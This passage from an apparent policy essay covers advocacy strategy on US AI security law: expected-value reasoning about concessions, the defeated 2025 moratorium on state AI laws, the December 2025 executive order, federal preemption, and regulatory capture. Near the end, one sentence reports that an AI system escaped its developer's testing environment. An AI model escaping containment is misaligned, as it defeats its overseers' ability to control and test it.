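A concession is worth making if it improves a bill's chances enough to outweigh the security it gives up. Suppose a strict bill would bring 100 units of security and has a 10% chance of passing, so its expected value is 10 units. If a concession cuts the bill's value to 60 units but wins a company's support, and that support raises the chance of passing to 25%, the expected value rises to 15 and the concession is worth making. If the support raises the chance only to 15%, the expected value falls to 9 and the advocate should refuse.

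Preemption further reduces the value of the weaker bill because it removes existing protection. If the bill would also override state laws worth 20 units, passing it adds only 40. Even with a 25% chance of passing, its expected gain is 10, no better than holding out for the strict bill.

### The attempt to ban state AI laws

When Congress overrides state laws, it normally puts a federal rule in their place, as it did for food labels in 1990 and trucking in 1994. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* notes that Congress had practically never overridden state laws without replacing them. In May 2025 the House passed President Trump's tax and spending bill by one vote, with a provision that stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years and set no federal rule in their place.

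The ban went further than most companies had asked for in writing. In their comments on the AI Action Plan earlier that year, Google asked for preemption with a national framework for frontier models, and OpenAI asked for preemption with a purely voluntary framework. The trade association TechNet suggested a pause on state laws about frontier models until national standards existed. Microsoft and Anthropic did not mention preemption. A lobbyist told Obsolete that the large companies all wanted a ban but feared that asking for one would look greedy, and that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was less cautious.

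Supporters put the ban in the tax bill because budget bills can pass the Senate by a simple majority. Provisions in such a bill have to affect the budget, so Senator Ted Cruz tied the ban to $500 million in new broadband grants. A state that took any of this money and enforced its AI laws would have risked its share of a larger, $42.5 billion broadband programme. Montana's share equalled 22% of its state budget and New York's 0.3%, so the threat was greatest for rural, Republican states, which were less likely to regulate AI.

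Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025) found that most companies largely left lobbying for the ban to the Chamber of Commerce and technology associations. American Edge, which Meta had given tens of millions of dollars, bought advertisements supporting it. Microsoft did warn publicly of 50 conflicting approaches to AI safety and security, although it had not raised the subject in its written comments. Anthropic's Dario Amodei opposed the ban as "far too blunt an instrument" because it came with no federal plan.

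The simple majority was a weakness as well as an advantage. Democrats were united against the tax bill, so Republican leaders could lose only three of their own senators. At least four told Bloomberg Government they had reservations about the ban. Marsha Blackburn wanted to preserve a Tennessee law that protects musicians from unauthorised AI imitations. Others objected to favours for large technology companies or to the loss of states' powers. Forty state attorneys general and dozens of advocacy groups also opposed the ban.

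A late compromise cut the ban to five years and tried to exempt laws on child safety and on people's names, voices and likenesses. But an exempt law still could not impose an "undue or disproportionate burden", a standard that companies could have argued over in court for years. Blackburn withdrew her support for the compromise, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. The margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz and other supporters of the ban voted with the majority once they had lost.

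The attempt may also have lost companies some allies. A consultant to the ban's opponents told Obsolete that the attempt had made it harder for national Democrats to speak against individual state bills, as Nancy Pelosi had done against SB 1047. New York's senators had taken no position on the RAISE Act by then. The consultant had an interest in saying this, but a politician who had just defended states' right to regulate AI would plausibly hesitate to attack a state for using that right.

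### The executive order of December 2025

Republicans in Congress tried again in November to preempt state enforcement of AI laws (Quinlan, 2025). That attempt also failed, and Trump then signed an executive order to preempt state AI laws (Arroyo, 2025).

An executive order can't repeal a state law, so Trump's order of 11 December 2025 works by indirect pressure. The text, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), directs:

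- the Attorney General to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court;
- the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state laws and deny those states some of their broadband money, as far as federal law allows;
- other agencies to consider withholding discretionary grants from states that enforce such laws;
- the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules;
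- White House advisers to draft a law preempting state AI laws, except those on child safety, data centre infrastructure and states' own use of AI.

The order's named exceptions do not include laws on securing frontier models. The order also revives the threat to broadband funding, five months after the Senate voted down a ban that relied on that threat.

The White House can also stop a state bill by opposing it. In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed HB 286, which would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It passed a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026, a White House office wrote to the state Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill then died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*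 (2026) recounts. The letter had no legal force, but a majority leader in a Republican state had little to gain from defying a Republican president.

### One national rule or many

Companies argue most often that complying with different state rules is costly. Trump's order claims that 50 sets of rules would be particularly hard on start-ups, but the state laws on frontier models put their main duties on large developers. Different rules also don't necessarily conflict, and companies can usually follow the strictest one everywhere. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which supported the ban, pointed out that state legislation contains 57 definitions of AI. When Obsolete asked him for two state laws that required incompatible things, he gave no example.

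But that lets the strictest state set the rule for the whole country. A developer trains a model once and sells it in every state, so a duty California imposes also affects customers in Texas, who can't vote in California.

National rules have another advantage in AI security. The most dangerous thieves are foreign intelligence services, and no state has an agency that can warn developers about them or judge whether a developer's defences would stop them. A developer that discovers its model weights have been stolen needs to reach one federal office quickly, and filing separate reports with several states would not help.

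The case for leaving states free to legislate rests largely on Congress's record. California passed a data privacy law in 2018 despite similar warnings about a patchwork of state laws, and six years later Congress still had not passed a national one. State senator Scott Wiener, who made this comparison, complained that the companies telling states to leave a subject to Congress were also blocking legislation there. States can also try ideas that Congress later adopts. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* points out that the independent audits in the Great American AI Act draft built on an Illinois bill. If the 2025 ban had become law, Illinois could not have enforced its version.

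That federal draft also shows how preemption can remove more state law than it replaces. Its main duties fell on large developers, but its three-year freeze covered state laws about the development of any AI model. The draft could have overridden three state laws on frontier developers, according to DLA Piper. In June 2026, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze, which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published. They warned that the freeze would cover state laws on privacy and discrimination, and predicted that companies would also use it in court to challenge laws it was not meant to cover.

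Much of the disagreement is about whether a federal law sets a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act set a ceiling on state rules about catastrophic risk, though it let states keep their protections for children. Its Republican sponsor presented this as a way to prevent a patchwork of state laws (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Broadband Breakfast reports that a summary published on 19 November by his Democratic co-sponsor, Lori Trahan, would let more protective state laws stand. That would turn the ceiling into a floor, but it would also remove much of what companies would gain by supporting the bill.

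For AI security, a federal ceiling on state rules is easiest to defend for theft reporting, provided the federal duty is already in force when the state duties end. It is harder to defend for the protection of model weights, because a developer that meets a stricter state standard will normally meet the federal one too. Banning state rules without imposing a federal duty does nothing for security.

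### The capture objection

Critics of bargaining with companies can argue that a weak law is worse than no law. In 1892 the railway lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the commission "satisfies the popular clamor for a government supervision of railroads", although its supervision was almost entirely nominal. He also expected the commission to adopt the railroads' view as it got older. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss 2014) reprints the letter but warns that it shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter predicted.

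An AI law could serve the same purpose. Suppose frontier developers help write a law that requires what they already do, in return for Congress overriding stricter state laws. Voters hear that the government has dealt with the problem. The new agency depends on the developers for technical advice, so it can rarely prove that a stricter rule would work. The companies can withdraw their support the day after the vote, but the preemption stays until Congress repeals it, and a repeal has to get past the same veto points that once protected the companies from a strict law. Weak regulation was among the outcomes that most worried the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed.

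Rules written without companies can fail in ways that help nobody. Many companies could not have met RAND's highest security level if a law had required it in 2024, or the 24-hour deadline first proposed for reporting cyber-incidents. *Regulatory Capture and Quality* presents a formal model in which openness to industry influence can improve rules, because companies supply information that regulators lack.

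This is a good reason to ask companies how to protect weights and how long it would take, but a much weaker reason to let them decide how much protection the public needs or whether states may ask for more. The technical questions are hard to separate from the policy ones, since an engineer who calls a measure unworkable may mean that it is impossible or only that it is expensive.

### A test for capture

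Carpenter and Moss think that people diagnose capture too easily. Under their definition, an industry captures regulation when it deliberately and repeatedly steers the rules, or the way officials apply them, towards its own benefit at the public's expense. To show it, a critic has to:

1. give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could prove wrong;
2. show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's;
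3. show that the industry acted with that intent, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Neither a company's motive nor its benefit from a policy is enough to prove regulatory capture. Carpenter and Moss accept that this strict standard will miss some real cases.

They also distinguish degrees of capture. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces a rule's benefits, but the public is still better off than with no rule. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government abolished or completely replaced the rule. In what they call corrosive capture, companies get a rule weakened or removed. One of their examples is the preemption of state mortgage laws in the 1990s and early 2000s, when federal banking regulators declared that these laws did not apply to the national banks they supervised.

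The ten-year ban is a useful concession to test because its history is unusually well documented. One account of the public interest holds that people should keep their existing protection against AI harms until a federal rule replaces it. This account meets the first requirement, because evidence that state laws cost more than the harm they prevent would count against it.

The House text moved far from that interest. It would have overridden more than 200 state laws, by the advocacy group Public Citizen's estimate, without replacing them. But the Senate removed the ban, so policy didn't change and the episode was at most an attempt at corrosive capture.

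Companies asked for preemption in writing, paid for advertisements and sent lobbyists, so they clearly acted on purpose. It is less clear that they caused the House vote. The policy analyst Adam Thierer had proposed a similar moratorium in 2024 for a think tank partly funded by Google and Amazon. Cruz and the White House adviser David Sacks also favoured a ban on principle, and several companies had asked for something milder. Even if the ban had passed, a careful critic could have called capture plausible but not proven.

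Capture can be harder to show in concessions that did become law. SB 53 requires developers to report some thefts of model weights only if someone is injured, which is clearly weaker on security than SB 1047. To call this capture, a critic would also need evidence of who asked for the injury condition, such as a letter or a marked-up draft.

### Steps for an advocate

Advocates can start by talking to engineers, before they have a text to defend. They can ask factual questions, such as how long it takes to confirm a theft or which measures would interrupt training. Asking engineers from several companies separately, and some who have left the industry, makes it easier to spot answers that reflect an employer's interest. But the first people consulted may frame the problem for everyone consulted later. Publishing a draft brings in a wider range of advice. Representative Scott Peters, a sponsor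 of the FRONTIER Act, said that comments from researchers and civil society had improved on the June draft. But publication also alerts opponents, and House Democrats had rejected that draft within hours.

Technical advice also goes out of date. King's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* praises the bill for licensing outside assessors instead of writing detailed standards into the statute. This keeps the rules flexible but gives companies another chance to weaken them after the vote.

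Advocates can then look for companies that the rule would help. Mandatory audits create work for auditors, and a rule on weight security creates customers for firms that sell secure hardware. A bank that buys AI services may want proof that its supplier is careful. Legislators will discount such support if the benefit to the company is obvious, and supporters may leave if an amendment removes that benefit. Supporters may also ask for favours. The June draft would have given independent assessors a liability shield, which might have attracted more firms to the work but would have given them less reason to do it carefully.

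Before counting a company as a supporter, an advocate should ask for its written position on the exact text of the proposal. Microsoft supported customer checks in 2023, but that support did not extend to the data the government later wanted providers to collect. To be useful, the letter should cover which clauses the company accepts, which changes would make it withdraw its support, and whether its trade associations will stay neutral. The associations matter because a company and its association can take different positions. TechNet, whose members include Anthropic, had asked for a limited moratorium on state laws before Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, attacked the broader one.

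Asking a company for a letter can backfire because its lawyers may respond with pages of amendments or put on record a refusal that is hard to reverse. An early refusal is still useful if it identifies the disputed clause. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported industry objections to the June draft's audits and data-sharing requirements, which gave the sponsors specific provisions to defend or change. Letters also provide a record of who asked for what, and claims of capture usually lack that evidence.

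Duties are easier to accept when they come with government help. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that the June draft combined audits with an extension, through fiscal year 2035, of the 2015 law on sharing information about cyber-attacks. The danger is that Congress passes only the help. Advocates can guard against this by asking for conditional help, such as legal protection only for companies that meet the security standard. Separating provisions can also help advocates oppose a bad bargain. Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), a letter of 18 June from advocacy groups, praised several of the draft's provisions but argued that Congress could pass them "on their own merits", without the freeze on state laws.

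Supporters from outside the industry make a bill look less like a favour to the industry, and Lorenz's findings suggest that a varied coalition helps in committee. The state lawmakers who signed the June letter ranged from Alex Bores, a New York Democrat, to Fiefia in Utah. Another letter against preemption, also from Americans for Responsible Innovation, had signatures from 176 Democrats, 103 Republicans and one independent. But the members of a wide coalition have many other concerns. The June letter covers children, artists, data centres, privacy and workers, and mentions new cyber risks only in passing. An advocate for AI security who joins such a coalition may help it win without getting any protection for model weights.

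### Fixing what will not be traded

It is easier to refuse a bad concession if the coalition has agreed in advance which ones it will refuse. On 16 September 2026, while senators were negotiating a federal AI bill, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the leaders of both parties in the Senate. The letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, sets out three minimum demands:

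- the government, and not the companies, must set mandatory and enforceable safety standards for advanced AI;
- audits must be mandatory and independent;
- federal law must be a floor that leaves states free to add stronger rules.

The signers also wanted whistleblower protections and safety rules for children's chatbots, but did not include these in their minimum demands. A senator could therefore drop the chatbot rules and keep the coalition's support, but could not do the same while overriding state laws. The senators' plan would have overridden state laws, so it failed the third demand before anyone had published a text. The July version of the FRONTIER Act also failed it, although it included federal minimum requirements and outside audits.

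The signers included Consumer Reports, Common Cause, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and several AI safety groups, but no AI developer. Having no developer among them made it easier for the signers to demand that companies not set their own rules, but it also meant the letter gave senators no evidence that companies could comply.

There is little sign that the letter changed the Senate talks, and it came when the chance to pass a bill before the elections was nearly gone. Trahan's November revision moved towards the third demand, but the letter can't be credited with that change. Trahan sits in the House, her party had just won control of Congress, and hundreds of state lawmakers had asked for much the same thing.

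Fixed demands risk blocking an imperfect bill that would have been better than nothing. They can also leave out something important. The September letter covers who sets standards and who checks them, but not the theft of model weights, so a bill could meet all three demands and leave weights unprotected. An advocate for AI security would want to add a fourth demand, such as a duty to report any theft of weights, even if it injures no one.

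### Winning against the companies

Advocates can also try to pass a rule over the industry's opposition. Public attention is the best way to do this when voters can easily understand the issue and dislike what companies are doing. The opponents of the ten-year ban could point to deepfakes, child safety and local control, and the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025) cites a Gallup poll in which 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security. But passing a measure is harder than stopping one, which is all those opponents had to do, because it must get through every veto point. Few voters will campaign over a technical question such as how a company should encrypt its servers.

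An incident can make a technical subject urgent, as chip smuggling did for the export bills of 2026. Advocates cannot choose when one happens, so the best preparation is to have a finished text, a sponsor, and a way to attach the text to a must-pass bill. Even then, an incident may not be enough. Sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act in the same week that an AI system escaped its developer's testing environment, and the bill was still in committee in September. Rules written in a hurry are also more likely to contain mistakes that an engineer would have caught.

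Seeking a state law makes sense when Congress is deadlocked and a state's legislature and governor broadly agree. Large developers will usually follow a big state's rule across the country. This route is less reliable where state leaders want to please a president who opposes the bill, as Utah showed. Fiefia's voters did not seem to mind the White House's disapproval. He beat a sitting state senator in the June primary with 69.5% of the vote, though other issues may have decided the race. A state can require a developer to guard its weights, but it can't share classified warnings about foreign hackers or control chip exports.

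Company support is worth making concessions for when the subject is technical, the companies hold information that the government needs, and the rule will depend on their cooperation after it passes. Reporting the theft of weights meets all three conditions. Support is worth much less when the main opponent is the president, because a company can't protect a legislator from him. Concessions also aren't worth making when a bill already has the votes, since they weaken the rule without improving the bill's chances.
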